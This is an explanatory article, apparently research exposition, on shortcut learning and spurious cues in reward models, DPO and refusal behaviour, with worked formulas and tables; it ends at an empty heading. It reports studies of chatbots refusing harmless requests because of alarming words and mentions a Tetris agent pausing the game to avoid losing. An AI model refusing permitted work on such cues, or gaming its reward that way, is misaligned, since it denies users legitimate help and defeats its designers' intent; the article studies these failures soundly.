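# Shortcut Learning and Spurious Cues in the Values AI Systems Learn

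## What a shortcut is and what counts as a learned value

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a system that learns from examples to pick up a rule based on a feature that only happened to accompany the right answer. The rule works on those examples but fails when the feature no longer accompanies the right answer. Researchers have studied this mostly in systems that sort images or sentences into categories, but AI systems also learn to score things as good or bad. A reward model grades a chatbot's answers, a game-playing agent estimates how promising its position is, and a chatbot treats some requests as harmful and others as fine. These evaluations also come from training, and they can rely on the wrong feature in much the same way.

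The classic case of a shortcut involves Hans, a horse that the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early twentieth century. Hans appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission that included a vet and a circus manager found no trickery. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes further tests. Pfungst held up number cards that no person present could see and had Hans tap the number. Hans was right in 8% of 49 such trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that no human knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the result.

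So the horse needed something from the questioner. Pfungst fitted large blinders. Hans gave two right answers in the 35 trials where he certainly could not see the questioner, and was right in 89% of the 56 trials where he could. The signal was a tiny movement of the head. Without realizing it, questioners leaned forward slightly after asking, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up a little when the count reached the right number. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

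The hidden cards show only that Hans could not read numbers, whereas the last experiment, which varied the cue deliberately, shows what he was using instead. The habit could have formed through rewards. A questioner who gives bread and carrots for right answers has to know those answers, so the jerk of the head and the correct count would nearly always have occurred together.

### Rules that pass the test

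Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave cases like this a single definition in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by sorting decision rules by the tests they pass. A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a system ends up with. Their toy example is a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

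Some rules, such as memorising each picture, fit the training pictures but fail on new pictures from the same source. These are overfitting rules. Engineers routinely check for them by setting aside a random part of the data and testing on it. A shortcut passes this check. The network in the example learned to go by location, and it did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters put stars and moons in other places, its accuracy fell to chance. The intended rule, which goes by shape, would have passed both tests.

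Counting white pixels would also have worked as a shortcut, because the moons were smaller than the stars. A test that keeps the original layout and sizes cannot show whether a system is using shape, location or pixel count, however many pictures it contains. Which rule a system learns depends on its design as well as its data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole image, could not have used location in this way.

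The harder test involves a *distribution shift*, a change between training and use in how often features occur or how often they occur together. A shortcut can still work after the first kind of change, but it fails when the cue or the intended feature appears without the other. Suppose a chatbot ought to refuse harmful requests, and in its training data every harmful request contains the word "kill" and no harmless one does.

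| Where | Request | Harmful? | Contains "kill"? | Intended rule | Word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How do I kill my neighbour? | yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| Training | How do I bake bread? | no | no | answer | answer |
| Use | How do I kill a frozen program? | no | yes | answer | refuse |
| Use | How do I drain a stranger's bank account? | yes | no | refuse | answer |

Both rules are perfect on the training rows, and they would stay perfect if harmful requests became ten times as common with the wording unchanged. The word rule fails in use on exactly the requests where the word and the harm don't match. If those requests make up 2% of the traffic, the rule is 98% accurate, so its errors barely lower an average score.

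### Where a learned value shows up

A *value association* is a learned link by which the presence of a feature raises or lowers a system's evaluation of something. The term does not imply that the system wants or feels anything. Some value associations are intended, such as the one that leads a reward model to score correct answers higher. Problems arise when the feature is a *spurious cue*, one that accompanies the intended feature in training but should not decide the evaluation. Researchers can measure value associations in four places.

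The most direct is the score of a reward model. Its training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, two answers, and a label saying which answer a person (or another AI system) preferred. The model itself is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, r. To get from labels to numbers, engineers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depend only on the difference between their scores:

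p = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

Adding 10 to both scores in this formula doesn't change the result, so the data can't show how good an answer is in absolute terms. The gap between the scores measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that this differs from how much better the winning answer is. A trivial improvement that everybody notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that half the labellers miss. The formula also treats every preference as a difference in reward. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that, under this assumption,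 an answer that wins more than half the time must have the higher reward. If labellers pick the more confident of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time, the more confident answer's reward must be 0.2 points higher.

A second place to look is the critic of a reinforcement-learning agent, which estimates future reward from the current situation and is used to train the part that acts. Researchers can edit the scene and see how the estimate changes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. Its critic's estimate was high at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to it.

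Preferences can also sit in the policy, the model that does the writing, without any separate scorer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on preference pairs directly, a method now known as DPO. They started from the older two-stage procedure, in which the policy π seeks high reward-model scores but pays a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally the same model before preference training. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by a factor Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

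r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) takes far too much computation because it requires summing over every possible answer. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the policy's *implicit reward*. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made one answer ten times more likely than before and another ten times less likely. Their implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46, which corresponds to a 61% chance that a labeller would prefer the first.

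A high probability alone is therefore not a sign of a learned preference, because only a change from the reference model counts. If the reference model already opened every answer with a compliment, and the trained model still does, preference training has attached no value to compliments.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports that implicit and explicit reward models have different faults even when they share the same data, loss and starting network. The implicit models relied more on superficial cues in the wording and often generalised worse, particularly when the wording shifted between training and test. Finding a value association in one kind of model therefore does not establish that the other kind has it.

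The final example is the judgement of harm that leads a chatbot to refuse. *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts that look unsafe, showed that several leading models refused harmless requests, which it attributed to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such refusals in the training data. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from the harmful queries used in safety training and keep the rest, so that a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without the usual safety behaviour refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up queries. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary helpful answers, it refused 71% of them, and 45% of loose paraphrases that kept only the general sense.

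In another run of the same experiment, the model was trained only on refusals and then refused 100% of the cleaned-up queries. But a model trained that way may well refuse anything, and this one also refused 96% of the loosest paraphrases. The decline from 71% to 45% is therefore better evidence that the model had come to associate refusal with the harmless parts of the training queries.

A single alarming word can make a model refuse a harmless request. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended one such word to harmless requests that the model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than when they appended a neutral word. In nearly all of those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so some of the effect may come from misreading the request rather than misjudging it.

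Refusal is an imperfect measure of whether a model assesses a request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models encode harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction and refusal mainly at the positions after it. A model may refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. When this happens, the spurious cue has become linked to refusing without changing the model's assessment of harm.

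### Spurious relative to what?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it arises by coincidence or because a third factor drives both variables. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, starts from that definition, but machine-learning researchers seldom apply it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal notion. Researchers objected far more often that a correlation failed to carry over to new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), did social or ethical harm (80), or was one a human would not have used (53). Many papers included more than one of these objections.

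The complaints can differ from the statistical definition and from each other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon, so brightness predicts the tides fairly well even though neither causes the other. They conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and usually reflects what the developer wanted. Similarly, watching the questioner's head was an excellent way for Hans to earn carrots, and it counted as a shortcut only because people wanted him to do arithmetic.

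With learned values, the cue is often something people have reason to like. A longer answer can be better because it says more, so a reward model that tends to score longer answers higher is not necessarily wrong. It has learned a shortcut if the designers meant to reward content and the score still rises when someone pads an answer. Once the designers have decided what should count, an experiment can hold those things fixed, vary the cue, and show whether the score changes.

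Researchers often have not decided exactly which conditions a correlation should hold under. Bell and Wang observe that those who demand correlations that "generalise" rarely specify the conditions, and no correlation holds under all conditions.

### Shortcuts and badly written rewards

Geirhos and colleagues include among their examples of shortcuts a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Under a narrower definition of "shortcut", this is a different kind of failure. The program successfully learned to avoid losing, which the reward penalised, but the designers had specified the wrong reward.

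Langosco and colleagues separate the two failures by how the system scores on the reward as written. If the reward is badly written, the unintended behaviour scores well, whereas an agent that has learned a cue in place of the goal scores badly once conditions change, even though its reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the coin experiment, makes this last point in its subtitle, "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals". The narrower usage is more helpful because the two failures need different repairs. Rewriting the reward will fix the Tetris program, but it won't help an agent whose reward was already correct and whose training never separated the cue from the goal.

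When a reward comes from human preferences, it is harder to tell a shortcut from a faulty reward learned correctly, because nobody writes the reward down. Suppose a reward model favours confident answers. If the labellers themselves preferred confidence at equal accuracy, the model has learned its labels correctly and the fault lies in the labels. If they cared only about accuracy, and the accurate answers in the data happened to be the confident ones, the model has taken a shortcut. Engineers could tell the two cases apart by showing the labellers new pairs in which tone and accuracy conflict. If they then train a policy against that reward model, the model's score is the policy's reward as written, so a policy that produces confident nonsense has learned its reward correctly.

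## Why gradient descent picks the easier cue

Training data usually fit many different rules equally well. Researchers call this *underspecification*. Suppose a reward model compares two answers on only two features. The label y is +1 if a person preferred the first answer and −1 if they preferred the second. The intended feature, x₁, is the difference in correctness, and it equals y in every training pair. The cue, x₂, is the difference in length, and it equals 3y. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the gap between the two scores:

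s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

It ranks a pair correctly when s has the same sign as y. In the training pairs this happens whenever w₁ + 3w₂ is positive. Weights of 1 and 0, which use only correctness, therefore rank every training pair correctly, and so do weights of 0 and 1, which use only length. The two rules disagree when the more correct answer is shorter.

More data with the same pattern can't favour either rule, so which rule the model learns depends on its *inductive bias*. Geirhos and colleagues use this term for all the assumptions built into a model, for example through its architecture. They also warn that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, so scaling up a dataset does not by itself remove the opportunity for a shortcut.

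### The two features, step by step

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss here is log(1 + e^(−ys)), known as the logistic loss, which is the −log σ formula for preference pairs in another form. Each step changes weight i by the average over the training pairs of

learning rate × σ(−ys) × y × xᵢ

The factor σ(−ys) is the error signal, and it is the same for both weights. It equals 0.5 when the score gap is zero and shrinks towards zero as the model ranks the pair correctly by a wider gap. The remaining factor, y times xᵢ, is 1 for the intended feature and 3 for the cue, so weights that start at zero grow in the ratio 1 to 3.

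The cue's values are also three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. When the two features conflict, correctness adds w₁ on the right side and length adds 9w₁ on the wrong side. The model gets every such pair wrong, and further training widens the gap. Repeating the cue has a similar effect to making it larger. If the cue came as nine separate inputs, each no larger than the intended feature, each would get the weight w₁ and together they would again contribute nine times as much.

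If the longer answer is the better one in only 95% of pairs, the cue's average pull on the first step is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7. The weights therefore start out in the ratio 1 to 2.7, and the model still gets every conflict wrong. But the training data now contain some conflicts, and the error signal from those pairs stays large while the signal from the others fades. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the whole dataset used at each step, the contributions change as follows.

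| Steps | Contribution of intended feature | Contribution of cue | Pairs where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.41 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.27 | 1.8 | wrong |
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.2 | wrong |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 1.5 | right |

The change comes after about 230 steps. Until then, the model's accuracy stays at 95% from the first step, and it is the same on new pairs from the same source. An engineer who stops training when accuracy stops improving will therefore keep a model that relies on length. The loss is more informative here because it keeps falling, from 0.11 at step 100 to 0.06 at the change.

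The cue then fades extremely slowly. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved that, for datasets of this kind, the cue's share shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The early steps, when all errors are about equally large, build the correlation into the weights. By the time the conflicting pairs dominate, the error signals are small, so the correction is slow. In the example, reducing the cue's contribution to a tenth of the intended feature's would take more than 50 million steps.

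To check this effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The repetition added no new images and left the intended rule as accurate as before, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the cue.

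### When longer training does not help

With unlimited training, the model in the example above would stop relying on the cue. On data that a weighted sum can sort perfectly, gradient descent on this loss slowly approaches the *max-margin* solution, meaning the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by at least 1. Here those weights are 1 for correctness and 0 for length.

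Real features vary in strength, which can change the result. Suppose the longer answer, when it is better, is sometimes more correct by only 0.2. In the few pairs where the shorter answer is better, it is more correct by at least 1. Using correctness alone would require w₁ = 5. Weights of 1.67 on correctness and 0.22 on length also satisfy every pair and are much smaller, so the max-margin solution permanently keeps some weight on length. It will rank a new pair wrongly if the shorter answer is better by 0.2.

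There is some reason to assume that the conflicting pairs are the easy ones, since a small group is less likely to contain hard cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found, on handwritten digits and on small photographs, that fitting more examples required larger weights. A model can therefore use the cue for the majority and fit the minority that contradicts it separately, with relatively small weights. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) also attributes shortcuts to the way training favors large margins. In the Waterbirds benchmark, which pastes birds onto photographs of land or water, the bird's body fully determines the label, but models trained in the ordinary way still use the background.

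### Predictivity and availability

The length cue had one advantage, its scale, and in the second version one disadvantage, its 5% error rate. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) named these two properties and varied them independently in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input, and it shows up when the network uses the feature more than its predictivity would justify.

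Their artificial datasets contained two hidden features. The intended feature was right 90% of the time, and the other was right at most as often. The experimenters multiplied each feature by a scale, mixed the two into an input of 100 numbers, and trained an eight-layer network on 3,200 examples. They then compared the network's decisions with those of a statistically optimal classifier. This comparison was necessary because the features were correlated, so even the best classifier would make some use of the weaker one.

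When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the one with the larger scale. If the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred the larger feature even when it was less reliable. This bias grew with the number of layers. Hermann and colleagues also found a bias against the intended feature when they kept the scales equal but hid that feature behind several nonlinear transformations, which the network had to undo to recover it.

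Models without any nonlinearity showed almost no bias, unlike the plain weighted sum in the worked example, which went badly wrong. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features and a squared-error loss, for which there is a single best set of predictions, so enlarging a feature only shrinks its weight in the solution. In the worked example, training did not settle on a single best solution, because either the two features tied or training stopped too early. A linear model's preference for the larger cue can therefore disappear with enough training on suitable data, while the deeper networks' preference persisted in these experiments.

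Hermann and colleagues also derived how a feature's scale trades off against its reliability in very wide two-layer networks with a standard nonlinearity (the ReLU). The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of its average from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The network would therefore favor the less reliable feature if its scale were only 1.24 times as large. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, so it does not predict how often a practical network will make mistakes.

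In image experiments, the networks classified pictures containing a circle and a square, with each shape's colour serving as a cue to the label. They relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable cue. On Waterbirds, where the bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on birds in the wrong setting far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, cutting patches out of the background or turning it grey improved accuracy on those pictures. These changes made the background harder to use without making the bird more reliable, so predictivity alone can't explain the improvement.

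Outside artificial data, it is harder to separate a cue's availability from how well it predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied a cue's correlation with the label and found that the cue's measured availability rose with the correlation. High measured availability may therefore partly reflect how predictive the cue was in the training data. The measure also missed a cue that the network learned later than another one.

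### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions before complicated ones. A feature that is linearly related to the label has an advantage over one that the network must compute in several stages. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks given two equally predictive features usually came to represent the one that was easier to decode from the untrained network. Sometimes the networks used a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label over a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related. Colour is often easier to extract than shape, and some maze agents have followed an object's colour when the two conflicted.

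This preference can also limit how much the network learns about other features. In *gradient starvation*, a feature that the network learns quickly removes the error signal needed to learn others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rare ones. The effect appears in the first version of the worked example, where the cue is perfect. When the score gap reaches 5, the error signal has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.01, and training has almost stopped. The intended feature's weight is then 0.5. Without the cue, it would have had to reach 5 to produce the same gap.

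*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network trained on the book can learn to follow the arrows instead of learning chess. Once it follows them it makes no more errors, so it has no signal left from which to learn chess. The paper defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. It proves that this happens in a simplified, very wide network when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples.

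If confident outputs shut off the error signal, then penalizing large outputs should preserve it and let the network learn slower features. *Gradient Starvation* tested this on photographs of celebrities, where a network had to tell blond from dark hair and only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. After ordinary training, the network was 95% accurate overall but 40% accurate on blond men. With a version of the penalty, accuracy on blond men rose to 83% and overall accuracy fell to 92%. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the experimenters tuned this version's four settings for the task.

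The same paper's experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence for starvation. The network had to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training examples, so its greater predictive power is enough to explain a preference for it.

### A shortcut of one pixel

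Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed in *One-Pixel Shortcut* that a cue as small as one pixel can be sufficient. They wanted a way to stop others from training on people's pictures without permission. They changed a single pixel in each training picture of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the same position and colour for every picture in a class. To choose the pixel for each class, they searched the possible positions and extreme colour values for the combination that differed most, and most consistently, from the original pictures.

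ResNet-18 reached nearly 100% accuracy on the altered training pictures after a few passes through the data. On ordinary test pictures it scored 15.6%, where guessing would give 10% and training on the original pictures gave 94.0%. Wu and colleagues then moved the altered pixels to other pictures at random, and in 72% of cases the network predicted the class associated with the pixel.

The altered pictures still contained everything needed for the intended rule, since a network trained on the originals classified 99.5% of them correctly. But the pixel predicted the class perfectly, so no training picture could have corrected a network that relied on it. The result also qualifies the finding that large objects are more available. One pixel covers about 0.1% of such a picture, but it was very easy to pick up because its position and colour never varied within a class.

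Covering random patches of the training pictures raised the score on ordinary test pictures to 62%, and adding other random distortions raised it to 80%. The patches sometimes hid the pixel, so training favored learning other features too.

### Does the network contain the intended feature?

A network that follows a cue may have failed to learn the intended feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. *Last-layer retraining* can help tell these apart. The final layer of a typical classifier is a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. The experimenter freezes the earlier layers and retrains only the final weights, using data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. If the network now follows the intended feature, the frozen layers must already have contained it.

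Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson stated their finding in the title of a 2022 paper, *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. An experiment by Hermann and colleagues supports this finding. They froze ResNet-50, a larger network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and trained only a new final layer to classify birds. How well it classified birds against the wrong background depended partly on how closely the background had matched the label when that layer was trained. The frozen layers were identical each time, so the differences must have come from the final layer's weights. Retraining that layer works as a remedy for the same reason, provided suitable data exist.

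The one-pixel network may have lacked the intended feature. Wu and colleagues found that its first layer extracted far fewer features of the pictured objects than the first layer of a normally trained network. The low test score alone would not have shown this, since a network that ignores a feature makes the same mistakes as one that lacks it. Pictures of a single early layer are also limited evidence, and retraining the final layer would have been a more direct test. A network trained from scratch on a perfect cue plausibly never builds the intended feature, because the cue alone can bring its errors close to zero.

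Nearly all of these experiments predate 2025, and they used networks that are tiny by current standards. Within that range, size made no clear difference. Wu and colleagues trained six networks with 0.37 million to 146 million weights on the one-pixel data, and their test scores ranged from 15% to 22% with no upward trend. The results on pretraining are mixed. Backgrounds still affected the pretrained bird classifier's predictions, though Hermann and colleagues concluded that pretraining helped. When Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the unaltered photographs and then on the altered ones, it ended up generalising badly.

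Language models get far more pretraining than any of these networks, but they are not immune to shortcuts, as the effect of a single alarming word on Qwen3.5-4B shows. Showing that scale weakens the tendency would require comparing small and large models trained on the same data with the same cue. In reward models, a missing feature is probably a less common problem than a badly weighted one. The underlying language model may well represent whether an answer is correct before training on any preference pairs, and the pairs then determine how much correctness counts relative to length or tone.

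## How preference data give weight to irrelevant features

The length cue in the previous section gained weight because few or no training pairs matched a short correct answer with a longer incorrect one. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out what DPO learns when the data contain many such pairs and training continues until the weights settle. They conclude that a cue generally keeps some weight at the optimum, however many pairs the training set contains. The algebra is sound, but whether it applies to a given dataset depends on how people chose between the answers and how engineers selected the pairs.

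### DPO as logistic regression

The analysis assumes a *log-linear policy*, which gives each answer a probability proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of the answer's features. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is then a weighted sum too, apart from a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels. With two features, the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected answer is

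s = β(θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂)

Here d₁ is the preferred answer's correctness minus the rejected answer's, d₂ is the same difference for length, and each θ is a weight, measured as a change from the reference model. DPO minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−s)), which is logistic regression on the feature differences. A reward model that scores answers by a weighted sum minimises the same loss with β = 1, so the results also apply to it.

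Logistic regression has no general formula for the best weights, because the error signal σ(−s) is a curve. Near zero the curve is almost straight, and σ(−s) is about 1/2 − s/4. This approximation is off by less than 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for gaps up to 2. Putting it into the average gradient of the loss gives

−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ

The vector μ contains the average of each difference, so it records how much more correct and how much longer the preferred answers are. Σ is the *second-moment matrix*. Its diagonal entries are the averages of d₁² and d₂², and its off-diagonal entry, the cross term, is the average of d₁ × d₂. The cross term is positive when the more correct answer tends to be the longer one. The weights stop changing when the gradient is zero, which happens at

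θ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ

If both diagonal entries are 1 and the cross term is c, the weight on length is

θ₂ = 2(μ₂ − cμ₁) / (β(1 − c²))

and the weight on correctness is the same expression with μ₁ and μ₂ exchanged.

Swapping the winner and the loser of a pair reverses the sign of both differences but leaves their squares and their product unchanged. Σ therefore depends on which answers people compared but not on which ones they chose, while μ depends on both.

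### Mean bias and correlation leakage

According to the formula for θ₂, length can get weight in two ways. Moya and colleagues call the contribution of μ₂ *mean spurious bias*, which arises when preferred answers contain more of the cue on average. They call the contribution of −cμ₁ *correlation leakage*, which arises when the cue correlates with the intended feature in the pairs, even if preferred answers contain no more of the cue than rejected ones. Three small datasets, all with β = 1 and ones on the diagonal of Σ, show how the two combine.

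| Dataset | μ (correctness, length) | Cross term | θ (correctness, length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.3 | 0 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| B | 0.4, 0 | 0.5 | 1.07, −0.53 |
| C | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0 |

Dataset A has mean bias and no leakage, and length gets three quarters of the weight that correctness gets.

In dataset B, the preferred answers are no longer than the rejected ones, but length still gets a negative weight. The cross term shows that correct answers tend to be long. Since correct answers also tend to win, we would expect long answers to win more often than short ones. They don't, so the best fit penalizes length and raises the weight on correctness to compensate. The term "leakage" is slightly misleading here, because a positive correlation with the intended feature lowers the cue's weight.

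Dataset C has both mean bias and leakage, and they cancel exactly. The paper's main theorem allows for such cases. Under the theorem, if either the mean bias or the cross term is nonzero, the cue *generically* has a nonzero weight at the optimum, meaning that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible values. With two features, the cue's weight is zero only when μ₂ is exactly c times μ₁, which has probability zero if the three numbers are picked at random.

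### When the channels cancel

Preference data do not come from picking μ and Σ at random, because the way people choose links the two. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that they prefer the first of two answers with probability σ(θ_true · d), where d is the list of feature differences between the first answer and the second. For small gaps this probability is about 1/2 + (θ_true · d)/4. The winner-minus-loser difference is d if the first answer wins and −d if it loses, so its average for that pair is (θ_true · d)/2 times d. Averaging over all pairs gives

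μ = Σθ_true / 2

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum makes Σ cancel, and with β = 1 the learned weights equal θ_true. Dataset C comes from annotators who give correctness a weight of 0.8 and ignore length. The answers they prefer are longer on average only because correct answers tend to be longer, and the fit correctly gives length zero weight. The result also holds without the straight-line approximation. With enough data, logistic regression recovers the true weights exactly if the Bradley-Terry model holds for the features in the fit and Σ has an inverse.

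The other two datasets can be read the same way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, dataset A's annotators reward length with a weight of 0.6, and dataset B's annotators dislike it. On this reading, the model has learned what the annotators wanted in both cases.

This is a problem for the argument because Moya and colleagues assume that human preferences stay the same when the cue changes and the intended features do not. Combining that assumption with the Bradley-Terry model leads to the exception in the theorem. They anticipate this objection and reply that their theory doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model and depends only on the statistics of feature differences. That is true of the formula, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether the μ and Σ of a real dataset lie off the line where the channels cancel.

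Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) state the conclusion more strongly in their summary of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. They write that DPO and training against a separate reward model make AI systems care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited preference data, none of it misspecified. Dataset C shows that this does not hold for every such feature. In that dataset, length correlates with true value and the annotators make no systematic mistake, but the weight on length is zero.

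### What keeps weight on a cue

A cue keeps its weight at the optimum only if at least one of these assumptions fails. Most obviously, annotators may respond to the cue itself. People who like long answers for their own sake will produce data like dataset A. The fault then lies in the labels, as it does when labellers prefer a confident tone.

A cue can also stand in for an intended feature that is missing from the model's inputs. Suppose annotators give completeness a weight of 0.8 when they choose, but the model has no feature for it. If length has a cross term of 0.5 with completeness and none with the features the model has, length gets a weight of about 0.4, even though the annotators ignored it, because it carries information about completeness. This problem seems likely in practice, since helpfulness is much harder to extract from a text than length.

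The noise in the annotators' choices may also differ from what the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Suppose annotators ignore length and pick the more correct answer 75% of the time, whether it leads by 1 or by 3 in correctness. Answers that lead by 1 are also longer by 1, while answers that lead by 3 are the same length as their rivals. For the model to predict 75% in both kinds of pair, the score gap must be ln 3, or about 1.10, in each. The only weights that achieve this are 0.37 for correctness and 0.73 for length. A model with those weights will get a new pair wrong if the more correct answer leads by 1 but is shorter by 1. However, if the feature differences follow a joint normal distribution, a wrong noise model rescales the weights but leaves an irrelevant cue's weight at zero.

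Finally, the way engineers select pairs can create a preference that no annotator had. Suppose they discard half of the pairs in which the shorter answer won, perhaps because an older reward model that scores longer answers higher flagged those labels as errors. This doubles the odds that the longer answer wins among the remaining pairs. If the two lengths always differ by exactly 1, length gets a weight of ln 2, or 0.69. Choosing pairs by their features before anyone labels them doesn't have this effect, as long as length still varies separately from correctness.

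When that proviso fails, the data cannot determine the cue's weight. Moya and colleagues give an example in an appendix on reward models, with five items, three intended features, and one cue that equals the second intended feature in every item. The annotators' true weights are 0.1 on that feature and 0 on the cue, but comparisons between the items determine only the sum, 0.1. Gradient descent from zero gives each a weight of 0.05, and even unlimited data of this kind would not change that. Only pairs in which the cue varies alone could separate the two weights, which is the idea behind tie training, the paper's proposed remedy. The annotators in this example follow the Bradley-Terry model and ignore the cue, so the example supports the claim that flawless preferences are not enough, but it falls outside the theorem because Σ has no inverse.

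### Why more data does not remove the error

To measure what happens when a cue stops accompanying the better answers, Moya and colleagues use the *expected margin*, the average score gap between the better and the worse answer. For the model trained on dataset A, the margin in training is

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

Suppose that in use the better answers are the shorter ones, with an average length difference of −0.6, and nothing else changes. The margin becomes

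0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.04

so on average the model scores the worse answer slightly higher. If length merely stopped predicting quality, the margin would be 0.32, which is still positive. But random differences in length would then shift the score gap of a typical pair by 0.6 in one direction or the other, enough to reverse many individual rankings.

Moya and colleagues compare the learned weights with the best possible weights for the new conditions and split the shortfall into two terms. The *estimation term* comes from having a limited sample, and their bound on it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The *shift term* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited training data from the same source. More pairs from that source don't reduce it, because they only make the estimates of the same μ and Σ more precise. In dataset A, the average length difference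 will typically miss its true value of 0.3 by about 0.03 in a sample of 1,000 pairs and by about 0.003 in a sample of 100,000. With more pairs, the weight on length therefore gets closer to 0.6, not to zero.

The four conditions above therefore matter in practice. A finite sample from annotators like those behind dataset C will also give length some weight, but that weight is estimation error, which more data will remove.

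### Experiments with known cues

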